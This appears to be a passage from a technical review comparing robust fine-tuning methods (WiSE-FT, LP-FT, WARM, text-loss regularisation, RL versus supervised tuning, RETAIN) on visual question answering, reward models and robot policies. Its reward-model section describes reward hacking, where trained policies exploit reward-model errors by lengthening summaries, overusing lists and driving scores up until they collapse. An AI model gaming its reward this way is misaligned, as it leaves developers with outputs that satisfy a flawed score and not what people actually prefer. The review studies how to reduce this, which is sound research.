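WiSE-FT lost 9.2 points on the shifted average and 14.9 on the reference data. Huang's team give two explanations: fine-tuning had not reduced robustness, and the zero-shot and fine-tuned models were not linearly connected. Their scores support only the first. WiSE-FT averaged 53.5 on the shifted sets, above the midpoint of 49.9 between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. It also beat the midpoint on eight of the nine individual shifted sets and on VQAv2. If the two models were not linearly connected, the averaged model would normally score below the midpoint. Averaging seems to have worked about as well as one could expect with such a weak zero-shot model.

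Averaging can help even when one of the two models is weak, as CLIP's original gain on iWildCam showed. A value of α closer to 1 might also have suited PaliGemma better, as it did the JFT image network. The FRAMES-VQA results cover only the default, α = 0.5, so they are good evidence against using that setting on this task but weaker evidence against averaging in general.

LP-FT also did worse than plain fine-tuning. The theory gives little reason to expect a gain here, since PaliGemma already has a working output layer, and training that layer alone first lowered the score on the far shifts by 6.5 points. LP-FT did even worse when the team tuned the model on another set of questions, GQA. Plain fine-tuning then scored 57.1 on the six near sets and LP-FT scored 43.9, below the untuned model's 45.7.

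Huang's team repeated the comparison on a tenth of the VQAv2 data, once by fully fine-tuning PaliGemma and once with LLaVA-7B, another model that answers questions about images. The table shows each method's gain or loss relative to plain fine-tuning, averaged over the nine shifts.

| Method | PaliGemma, LoRA, all data | PaliGemma, full fine-tuning, 10% of data | LLaVA-7B, LoRA, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
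| LP-FT | −3.3 | −4.2 | −28.0 |
| WiSE-FT | −9.2 | – | −17.6 |
| FTP | −0.5 | +4.4 | −1.9 |
| SPD | +0.9 | +4.1 | +1.7 |

SPD is the only method that helped in all three settings. Both distance-based methods gained most when all of PaliGemma's weights could change, which makes sense because LoRA already limits how much the model can change. FTP made its gains there while losing only 0.4 points on the reference data. This is some of the better evidence that a method of this kind can help outside image classification without relying on the zero-shot model's answers.

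The LLaVA column exaggerates how badly averaging can fail. LLaVA scored only 3.3% on VQAv2 before tuning, which is implausibly low for a model built to answer such questions. Answers are scored by how well they match the short answers people wrote, so a model that replies in full sentences would score close to zero even when it is right. Fine-tuning may have mostly trained LLaVA to use the expected format, and averaging would then have partly undone that training.

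SPD's advantage needs confirmation from another group. FRAMES-VQA, SPD, FTP and DiGraP all come from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech. The FRAMES-VQA team tuned the penalty strengths on held-out VQAv2 data but listed only the standard α = 0.5 for WiSE-FT. SPD's 0.9-point lead with LoRA could easily disappear under different settings, though the gains of about four points with full fine-tuning are harder to dismiss.

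## Tests on reward models

A reward model scores a language model's outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another AI model pick the better of each pair, and train the reward model to score the preferred response higher. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

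For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the usual training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A reward model's accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher, so guessing gives 50%.

### How the policy creates a shift

Using a reward model to train a policy shifts the reward model's inputs. The policy's responses start out somewhat like those in the preference data, but training changes them in whatever way raises the score, including ways that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In contrast, when an animal classifier receives images from a camera in a new forest, the shift in its inputs doesn't depend on what the classifier does.

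Developers usually limit it with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the best possible policy under such a penalty. If π₀ is the starting model and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy writes response y with probability proportional to

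π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

If the reward model scores one response a point too high, the policy will produce it e^(1/λ) times as often, relative to the other responses, as it would with correct scores. That factor is 2.7 when λ = 1 and 55 when λ = 0.25, so a weaker penalty makes the policy produce overrated responses more often.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a chatbot experiment in which about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data used a list format. After reinforcement learning with any of three reward models, about half of the policy's responses used one.

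### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measures separately how shifts in prompts and shifts in responses affect a reward model. The model is public and was trained on English text. The paper tests it on summaries of online posts, then translates the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Accuracy and calibration error are both in percent.

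| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, which changes the responses. The team also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident on responses only somewhat unlike its training data. A policy would produce such responses early in training.

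Translating the prompts may have had little effect because the reward model judged the summaries partly without comparing them to the posts, rather than because it was robust. Even when the prompts consisted entirely of random words, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The study covers one reward model and one dataset, and a policy doesn't normally drift into another language. It also doesn't test a remedy.

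### WARM

The best-known attempt to apply robust fine-tuning to reward models is WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, which Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, developed at Google DeepMind. A reward model's new output layer rules out ordinary WiSE-FT, so WARM averages several fine-tuned reward models, as a model soup does. The steps are:

1. Take a pretrained language model that has already learned to write summaries from examples. Add an output layer that gives a single score, and train that layer alone. Every reward model starts with this same layer.
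2. Fine-tune the whole network several times on the preference data, varying the order of the examples, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training). The runs also start from slightly different checkpoints of the summary-writing model.
3. Average the weights of the resulting reward models.
4. Use the averaged model's scores to train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty.

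The first two steps amount to LP-FT, which Ramé's team used to help keep the models linearly connected. The single reward models they compared against had the same starting layer, so the results don't show how much LP-FT contributes.

All the main experiments use one task, summarizing Reddit posts. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3, and a large Google model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each pair. To test under distribution shift, the team collected 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other models, some already trained with reinforcement learning. Compared with translation, this is much closer to the shift that occurs when a reward model is used in practice.

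On these pairs, averaging the weights of two reward models raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, from about 76%. Ensembling, which averages the models' scores instead, worked about as well but required running both models.

The weight-averaged model and the ensemble differed more when 25% of the training labels were deliberately swapped. The weight-averaged model's predictions matched the wrong labels less often, so it had memorized fewer of them. It was also slightly more accurate on shifted pairs.

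Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which each run learns to use feature j with probability pⱼ. A run that learns the feature both extracts it from the text and gives it weight in the output layer. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence proportional to pⱼ. Averaging the weights multiplies both the extraction and the output weight by pⱼ, so the influence is proportional to pⱼ². If 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn a quirk of some mislabelled examples, the useful feature has 4.5 times as much influence as the quirk when scores are averaged, and about 20 times as much when weights are averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods, even if it is misleading.

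The effects on the policy were much larger than the gains in accuracy. With PaLM-L as the judge, summaries from a policy trained with an average of six reward models beat those from a policy trained with the best single one 79.4% of the time. They beat summaries from the model before reinforcement learning 99.8% of the time, but policies trained with the other reward models also beat that model. When the team used WARM only to select the best of many summaries, its choice beat a random one up to 92.5% of the time.

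Scores from a separate, larger reward model showed a similar pattern. For each policy, they rose at first and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model it was training on. Averaging more models delayed the collapse, but averaging ten gave no higher peak score than averaging six.

These win rates measure agreement with the AI model that labelled the training data, so they don't directly show what people would prefer. The team also ranked its ten reward models by accuracy on the shifted pairs and averaged the best ones. A developer would need labelled data from the shifted distribution to do the same, though the best single model was chosen using the same ranking. To save computation, the team tested ensembles of only two models. WARM beat the ensemble at that size, but we don't know how an ensemble of six would have done.

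### Errors that the averaged models share

Like a model soup, WARM requires models that start from the same pretrained weights. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that such models tend to make the same mistakes. They pretrained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

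All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. The team then used one model to select the best of several responses and scored that response with the others. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model gave the response higher scores than models with different pretraining did. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

Combining reward models with different pretraining also worked better than combining ones with the same pretraining. When the largest models selected summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with different pretraining reached 90%. WARM requires its models to share a start, which on this test would rule out more than half of the gain from 85.3% to 90%.

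The limits of averaging follow from a simple calculation. Write reward model i's score as

rᵢ = r* + b + εᵢ

where r* is the correct score, b is an error all the models share, and εᵢ is an independent error with variance σ². The average of n models has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, that is 1.25 for one model and 0.45 for five, but it can never fall below 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a corresponding result for policies. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble does as well as one trained on the correct reward. If the models share an error, the policy can still exploit it.

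Some errors remain even when the pretraining varies. Eisenstein's team found that even their more diverse ensembles rewarded longer summaries, and the policy's summaries doubled in length. The chatbot policy trained on an ensemble overused lists, as did the policies trained on single models. Many of these errors probably come from the preference data, which every ensemble member learned from. The pretraining runs also used the same collection of text, so they may not have been very diverse.

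*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble that shares even more. Its ten reward models are ten output layers on one Gemma backbone, with only 20,480 trainable weights in total. Training them takes little compute, but disagreement among the ten can't reveal an error in the features they all use.

Ramé and colleagues accept much of this objection. They acknowledge that an ensemble can combine different architectures and pretraining runs, which WARM can't, and that if every reward model relies on length, their average probably will too. They argue for WARM because it takes no more compute to run than one model and reduces errors that only some runs make. The larger reward model they used to check the policies had different pretraining, so errors from shared pretraining can't alone explain WARM's gains there. But this check could still have missed errors learned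 from the preference labels.

Most of the evidence for WARM therefore concerns variance, the differences between runs that averaging cancels out. Ramé and colleagues describe weight averaging as "a variance reduction method".

Averaging may also preserve some pretrained ability. Each run moves the weights partly in a direction shared by all runs and partly in its own. Averaging cancels much of the movement specific to each run, so the averaged weights usually lie closer to the pretrained weights than those of a typical run. One could test this by interpolating a single reward model back toward the linear-probed model it started from, moving it as far as averaging does. If that helped as much as WARM, preservation would be the better explanation.

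### Keeping the ability to write text

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to protect the backbone directly. A reward model normally discards the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next word. They kept it alongside the new scoring layer, so that both used the same features, and trained with the loss

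L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text

L_text improves when the original layer gives the preferred responses a higher probability, and α is usually 0.01. The method follows from Kumar's argument that a random output layer distorts pretrained features. Requiring the features to still support text generation limits how much the scoring layer can distort them.

The team tuned Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They tested it on two datasets whose prompts and responses differ from the training data. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench records people's preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives accuracy by number of training pairs.

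| Method | HHH, 8,000 | HHH, 40,000 | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 8,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone frozen | 68.8 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary training | 65.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | – | 72.2 | 76.8 | – | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Text loss on preferred responses | 71.9 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
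| Text loss on pretraining text | – | 74.5 | 79.2 | – | 72.9 | 74.3 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training did worse than training with a frozen backbone on HHH-Alignment, as Kumar's explanation predicts, but about equally well on MT-Bench. With more data, ordinary training did better on both. The pretrained features were evidently not good enough to keep frozen, much like RoBERTa's on the sentiment tests.

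Training with the text loss gave better results than ordinary training in every column, and the gain on HHH-Alignment was larger with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000. Results were similar with a second backbone, Mistral-7B, on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. With 40,000 pairs, a version of the method raised the average from 68.2% to 78.3%, while an ensemble of three reached 69.3%. With 400,000 pairs, the method's gain was 3.2 points.

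The last row of the table is the best evidence that preservation matters. Yang's team applied the text loss to web pages, books and scientific papers, which contain no information about which chatbot responses people prefer. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as using the preferred responses. With 40,000, it gave half the gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. The other half of the HHH gain may come from learning what good responses look like.

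The comparison with ensembles also suggests, though more weakly, that more than variance is involved. The three members differed only in random seed, so the ensemble could not correct for overfitting to the same small training set. Almost any added loss might reduce such overfitting. Measuring how far the features moved, and whether smaller movements went with higher accuracy, would help separate the explanations.

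The method also produced better policies. GPT-4o compared responses to 100 prompts from policies trained with the new reward models and policies trained with ordinary ones. The new method won 68% of the comparisons and lost 27% with Gemma reward models, and won 73% and lost 21% with Mistral. Yang's team used no KL penalty in these runs, which makes reward hacking more likely, so the advantage could be smaller in normal use.

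### Training for the worst case

A reward model can also be made more robust without trying to preserve its pretrained abilities. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train for the worst distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the training data. In each batch, their method moves a share ρ of the total weight from the examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. With ten examples and ρ = 0.2, the two with the lowest loss get no weight, and the one with the highest gets three times its usual weight.

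For Gemma-2B tuned on 400,000 pairs, this made little difference to the RewardBench average, which rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2. The standard errors were 0.4 and 0.5, so the gain could be chance. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The average dropped to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and to 46.4% at ρ = 1. At high values of ρ, training concentrates on the few hardest examples, many of which may be mislabeled.

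The text loss raised Gemma's RewardBench average by 3.3 points in Yang's experiments, which seems to favour it, but baseline scores differ between the two papers. Mandal and colleagues used the same backbone, dataset and number of pairs as Yang's team and copied their training settings, yet their ordinary reward model scored higher than both of Yang's models.

| Reward model (Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
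|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Yang and colleagues | 68.2 | 73.4 |
| With text loss, best version on each test, Yang and colleagues | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| Ordinary, Mandal and colleagues | 72.3 | 83.3 |

The comparison within Yang's paper is still fair, but the text loss may have helped by making up for a weak training run. It might add little to Mandal's stronger run.

HHH-Alignment may also be less of a shift than it appears, because Unified-Feedback includes hh-rlhf, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Mandal's team trained some models without hh-rlhf to check its effect.

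### Newer benchmarks

Recent benchmarks could settle some of these questions, but comparisons so far mostly concern other training choices. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, reports on reward models trained with different backbones, preference data, learning rates and numbers of epochs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results on seven benchmarks and credits its gains to careful selection of preference data. Testing WARM, the text loss and worst-case training from the same backbones on one of these benchmarks would be much more informative than comparing scores across papers.

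Some newer evidence supports the benefit of varied backbones. In *BaseReward* (2025), adding more varied reward models to an ensemble raised its average on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%, although the gain may have come from the added models being better at judging text. However, public reward models often have related origins. Four of the five tested in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) derive from Llama or Mistral models, so combining popular reward models may provide less variety than their number suggests.

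## Tests on reinforcement learning agents and robot policies

A policy is a model that chooses actions, such as moves in a video game or movements of a robot arm, and its actions affect what it sees next. If a robot drops a cup, it has to deal with a cup on the floor, which its training examples may never have included. An image classifier's mistakes don't affect which photograph it sees next.

How much this affects fine-tuning depends on how the policy learns. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from its own attempts and a reward for success, so it gets no practice at the later stages of a task until it can complete the earlier ones. In imitation learning, it learns to copy recorded demonstrations, so the training data is fixed, but its mistakes can still take it into unfamiliar situations when it is in use. If a policy copies an expert correctly 97% of the time at each step, and any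 mistake ruins the attempt, it will get through 100 steps in only about 5% of attempts.

### Skills lost before the agent needs them

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide the situations in a task into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only by getting through the close ones. Pretraining may have taught the agent to handle far situations, but early fine-tuning takes place almost entirely in close ones and can destroy those skills before the agent can use them.

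This can happen in two ways. In one, pretraining covered only the far part of the task. In the other, the agent learned the whole task by imitating an expert, but its small errors add up and it rarely gets far. The team tested four methods of preventing the loss:

- EWC is the penalty on changing important weights that Hwang's team tested on the ImageNet variants.
- Behavioural cloning stores situations from pretraining and penalizes the agent for choosing differently in them than the pretrained policy would.
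- Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the situations the agent is currently meeting.
- Episodic memory keeps pretraining examples in the pool of past experience that the agent learns from, which only some RL algorithms have.

Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both penalize the KL divergence between the pretrained policy π₀ and the current policy π:

penalty = average over situations s of KL(π₀(s) ‖ π(s))

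They differ only in which situations they average over, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

The largest test used NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels are different every time. The pretrained agent had learned from 115 billion recorded steps by a rule-based bot. It scored about 5,000 points, the best result for a neural network at the time, but it rarely left the first level. Plain fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. With kickstarting, it scored over 10,000 points. Behavioural cloning came second and also beat the old record, while the agent trained with EWC eventually got worse.

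In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms, the team pretrained an agent on Room 7 and later rooms, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. With plain fine-tuning, the agent's success rate in Room 7 fell while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover when the agent reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning, success in Room 7 stayed stable, and the agent learned the whole game faster and scored higher. EWC also preserved the skill in Room 7, but the agent's overall score levelled off below the score with behavioural cloning.

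A simulated robot arm showed the same problem. It had to complete four jobs in a row and could already do the last two. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, whereas behavioural cloning produced a policy that completed all four 80% of the time.

Kickstarting failed in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm because it made the agent imitate the pretrained policy in early situations where that policy had no training. In NetHack, the pretrained policy was reasonable everywhere, so imitating it did less harm. Even there, kickstarting was poor at preserving the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon. The agent did not reach the puzzle early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting's imitation penalty did not apply to it, whereas behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle throughout.

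Wołczyk and colleagues measured only success on the new task. Preserving an old skill helped because the new task required it, so these results don't show that an agent would cope better with an altered game. They do suggest that averaging the weights after training, as WiSE-FT does, may be too late for reinforcement learning, because an agent that has lost a skill can't practise the stages that depend on it. The team did not test WiSE-FT, and all their networks had fewer than a billion weights. They also warn that retention methods can hold an agent back if its pretrained policy is poor.

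### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is also a policy, with words as its actions. Developers can tune it by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on fixed example answers, or by reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own answers. Several studies have compared how well models retain their other abilities after each kind of training. They don't test shifted versions of the new task, so we can't tell from them which kind makes a model more robust in the sense used for CLIP.

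In *RL's Razor* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tuned a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also tuned OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Since any method forgets less if it learns less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each kind of training could reach. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with RL forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The language models kept almost all of their scores on six general benchmarks under RL, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after maths training.

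Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026, first released in 2025). They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The supervised examples came from a larger Llama model. The RL method was GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and "loss" is the average fall on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

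| Model and training | Instructions: gain | Loss | Knowledge: gain | Loss | Countdown: gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains only on instruction following and, by a small margin, on general knowledge with Qwen. A lower learning rate reduced its losses, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task.

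Both teams conclude that RL forgets less because its data is on-policy, or produced by the model being trained. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions. Models trained on on-policy answers, as two of the objectives required, retained more whether or not they were also trained to avoid wrong answers. Chen and colleagues removed other features of GRPO one at a time. Removing its usual KL penalty left forgetting about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler RL method without GRPO's way of scoring answers learned less but also forgot little.

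An invented example shows why training on a model's own answers changes it less. Suppose the task is to label a picture of a 4 with any even digit, and the pretrained model answers "4" 50% of the time, "9" 40% and "8" 10%. RL suppresses "9" and keeps the ratio of the two correct answers, so the model ends up answering "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17%. A supervised dataset might instead label every even digit "8", which would train the model to answer only "8". Both models are always right, but the KL divergence of the new answers from the old is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, after RL and ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, after supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of only 0 or 1, RL converges to the correct policy with the smallest such divergence.

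Chen and colleagues instead model behaviour as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training shifts probability to the new examples from the rest of the distribution, including the old curve. RL trains on outputs the model already produces, so it can move the new curve to its target and leave the old one in place. In their simulation, supervised training reduced the model's overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while RL largely preserved it, though RL too began to forget when the target was further away. The result depends on starting with two curves, since with one curve RL forgot slightly more than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves similar results for a mixture model, but the RL objective it analyses has a target that already includes the old behaviour,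 so it assumes part of the protection against forgetting.

Supervised fine-tuning can have some of the same benefit if its examples stay close to what the model currently produces. Chen and colleagues had the model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data and kept only the correct ones, and the model forgot little or nothing. When the model wrote examples only once, before training, forgetting was still severe.

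That last result fits poorly with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Keeping only the correct answers from the original model gives the target with the smallest KL divergence, so training on them should have been safe. But after training on general knowledge, the measured divergence was 39 for a small Llama model tuned on its own early answers, compared with 4 for the same model after RL. The team had sampled only five answers per question, and fitting a few samples closely can move a model a long way even when the distribution they came from is nearby.

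Comparisons at equal performance also leave out how much training each method needed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but that the model learned the new task more slowly with RL.

### Does a small change on the new task protect old ones?

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and claim that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. If so, a developer could use it to estimate forgetting without testing any old abilities.

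Their strongest evidence comes from a small network that learned to recognise clothing and then to label digits as odd or even. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the change in its weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. They also worked out which correct labels would change the model least, and a model given supervised training on those labels forgot even less than one trained with RL. In their language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

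A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights can prevent forgetting, but the weak result for weight changes suggests that two models equally far from those weights may have forgotten very different amounts.

Other teams have found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues checked, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A small Llama model trained by RL on Countdown had a divergence of 71 and lost nothing on other tasks, while a small Qwen model tuned on its own answers to knowledge questions had a divergence of 3 and lost 14 points. But divergences were much higher on Countdown for every method, so the numbers can't be compared between tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher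 divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation was based on only six models.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the new task is the wrong place to measure. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B·√(H·D/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's questions. Divergence on the new task can stand in for D only if the two tasks are similar. The guarantee itself is too loose to use directly. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, limiting the loss to 10 points would require D to be no more than 0.00002.

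They also argue that earlier studies made RL look too safe by using old or narrow datasets, which the model may have partly learned in pretraining. They tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five recent tasks, one after another: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. GSPO is another RL method, and CPO is their own. The last column gives the average score on 11 tests of other abilities, where the original model averaged 59.5.

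| Training | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

RL with GRPO clearly caused forgetting in this test, with losses of about 11 points on the tasks the model had learned and 6 on other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning led to losses of about 22 and 15 points, so the results still support the weaker claim that RL causes less forgetting. The KL penalty, which GRPO applies on the current task, seems to have helped this model somewhat, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tested.

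The same difference separated kickstarting, which limited the agent's changes on current situations, from behavioural cloning, which limited them on old ones.

CPO is a distance penalty that needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalizes changing them during later tasks. Marking the same number of weights at random gave almost no benefit over GSPO, so which weights are marked matters more than how many. On questions about real-world photographs, CPO scored 49.4 and the original model 68.2, a large loss that isn't apparent from the average for other abilities.

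### Averaging a robot policy with its pretrained version

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the WiSE-FT experiments outside classification. Its method, RETAIN, uses the WiSE-FT formula to average a robot policy's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The policy learns by imitation, not reinforcement learning. The tests cover unseen versions of the new task and retention of other skills.

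The backbones are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), developers usually make one by further training an image-and-text model on demonstrations from many robots. Like CLIP, these pretrained models can attempt a new task before fine-tuning.

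For the real-world tests, the team recorded about 50 demonstrations of a robot arm wiping a whiteboard and 100 of it putting plates in a dish rack. Each set came from a single setting with only minor variations. They then tested the tuned policies in that setting and in unseen ones with different objects, backgrounds and camera positions. They also ran three tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator, with about 45 demonstrations each. They compared RETAIN with plain fine-tuning and several alternatives:

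- LoRA
- freezing the language-model part of the policy and tuning the rest
- co-training, which mixes the new demonstrations with pretraining data
- training from scratch

On the real robot, the baselines scored 70–80% in the familiar setting but only 30–50% on average in unseen ones. RETAIN scored more than 60% in unseen settings with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard. It scored about the same as the baselines in the familiar setting, so the gain under shift did not come simply from a better policy overall. With CLIP, WiSE-FT had likewise improved accuracy on shifted data without losing any on ImageNet. RETAIN usually worked best when combined with co-training.

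The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because each real-world test had only ten trials. If each trial were scored as a success or failure and the true success rate were 60%, chance would typically move the score by about 15 percentage points. The scores also include partial credit, such as 0.2 for picking up the eraser and 0.8 for making the wiping motion without cleaning the board. Yadav and colleagues observed that plainly tuned policies tended to either finish the task or fail completely, while RETAIN's usually finished at least part of it. Partial credit therefore favours RETAIN, and its advantage in completed tasks may be smaller.

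In the simulator, which counts only complete successes, RETAIN also did better in unseen settings, but its lead over co-training was smaller. The team attributes the smaller lead to narrower pretraining, since the simulated policy was pretrained on about 5,300 demonstrations and the real robot's on at least 76,000. The difference in scoring could also have contributed.

The team chose RETAIN's α using one unseen scene and tested on two others. They chose when to stop training the real-robot baselines using only the familiar setting, which gave RETAIN another advantage. A developer would need to set up at least one unseen scene to choose α the same way. This advantage probably made little difference on the real robot, where the team tried only three values of α and chose 0.5, the WiSE-FT default, in three of four cases.

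In the simulator, α values between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best. Policies close to the pretrained weights almost never succeeded, because they had learned too little of the new task. This makes it more likely that α = 0.5 was simply a poor choice for PaliGemma in visual question answering.

Lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect as averaging the weights. In the simulator, it preserved more of the policy's other skills but gave worse results in unseen versions of the new task. The weights also followed a curved path during fine-tuning, so the averaged policy was unlike any checkpoint along the way.

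Two further experiments suggest where the benefit comes from. In the first, the team repeated the plates task with policies pretrained on 20,000 demonstrations, on 76,000, and on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. Averaging improved scores in unseen settings more when the policy had more pretraining data, but its effect in the familiar setting stayed about the same. This is consistent with averaging recovering general skills from pretraining, although the experiment covered only one task and three policies.

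In the second, they gave the vision, language and action parts of the policy separate values of α. On one simulated task, the best setting was 0.8 for the language part and 1 (fully fine-tuned) for the other two. Across all three simulated tasks, averaging only the language part worked about as well as averaging everything. Freezing the language part throughout training had worked much worse on the real robot, so that part apparently needs to change, but less than it does in plain fine-tuning.

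RETAIN also performed about as well as the pretrained policy in 44 real-world trials of other skills. Four of those trials involved putting a plate in a dish rack or cleaning a whiteboard, so the test overlapped slightly with the new tasks. It covers only skills and would not reveal an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal. When the team taught one policy the plates task and then the whiteboard task, averaging after each, the resulting policy beat co-training on both tasks in familiar and unseen settings.

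### Later robot studies

RETAIN did not help when another group used it with reinforcement learning. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and LoRA to train robot policies on sequences of LIBERO tasks. The table shows average success rates (%) on the trained tasks at the end of each sequence.

| Task set | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
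| Spatial | 57 | 81.2 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Object | 56 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 76.6 |
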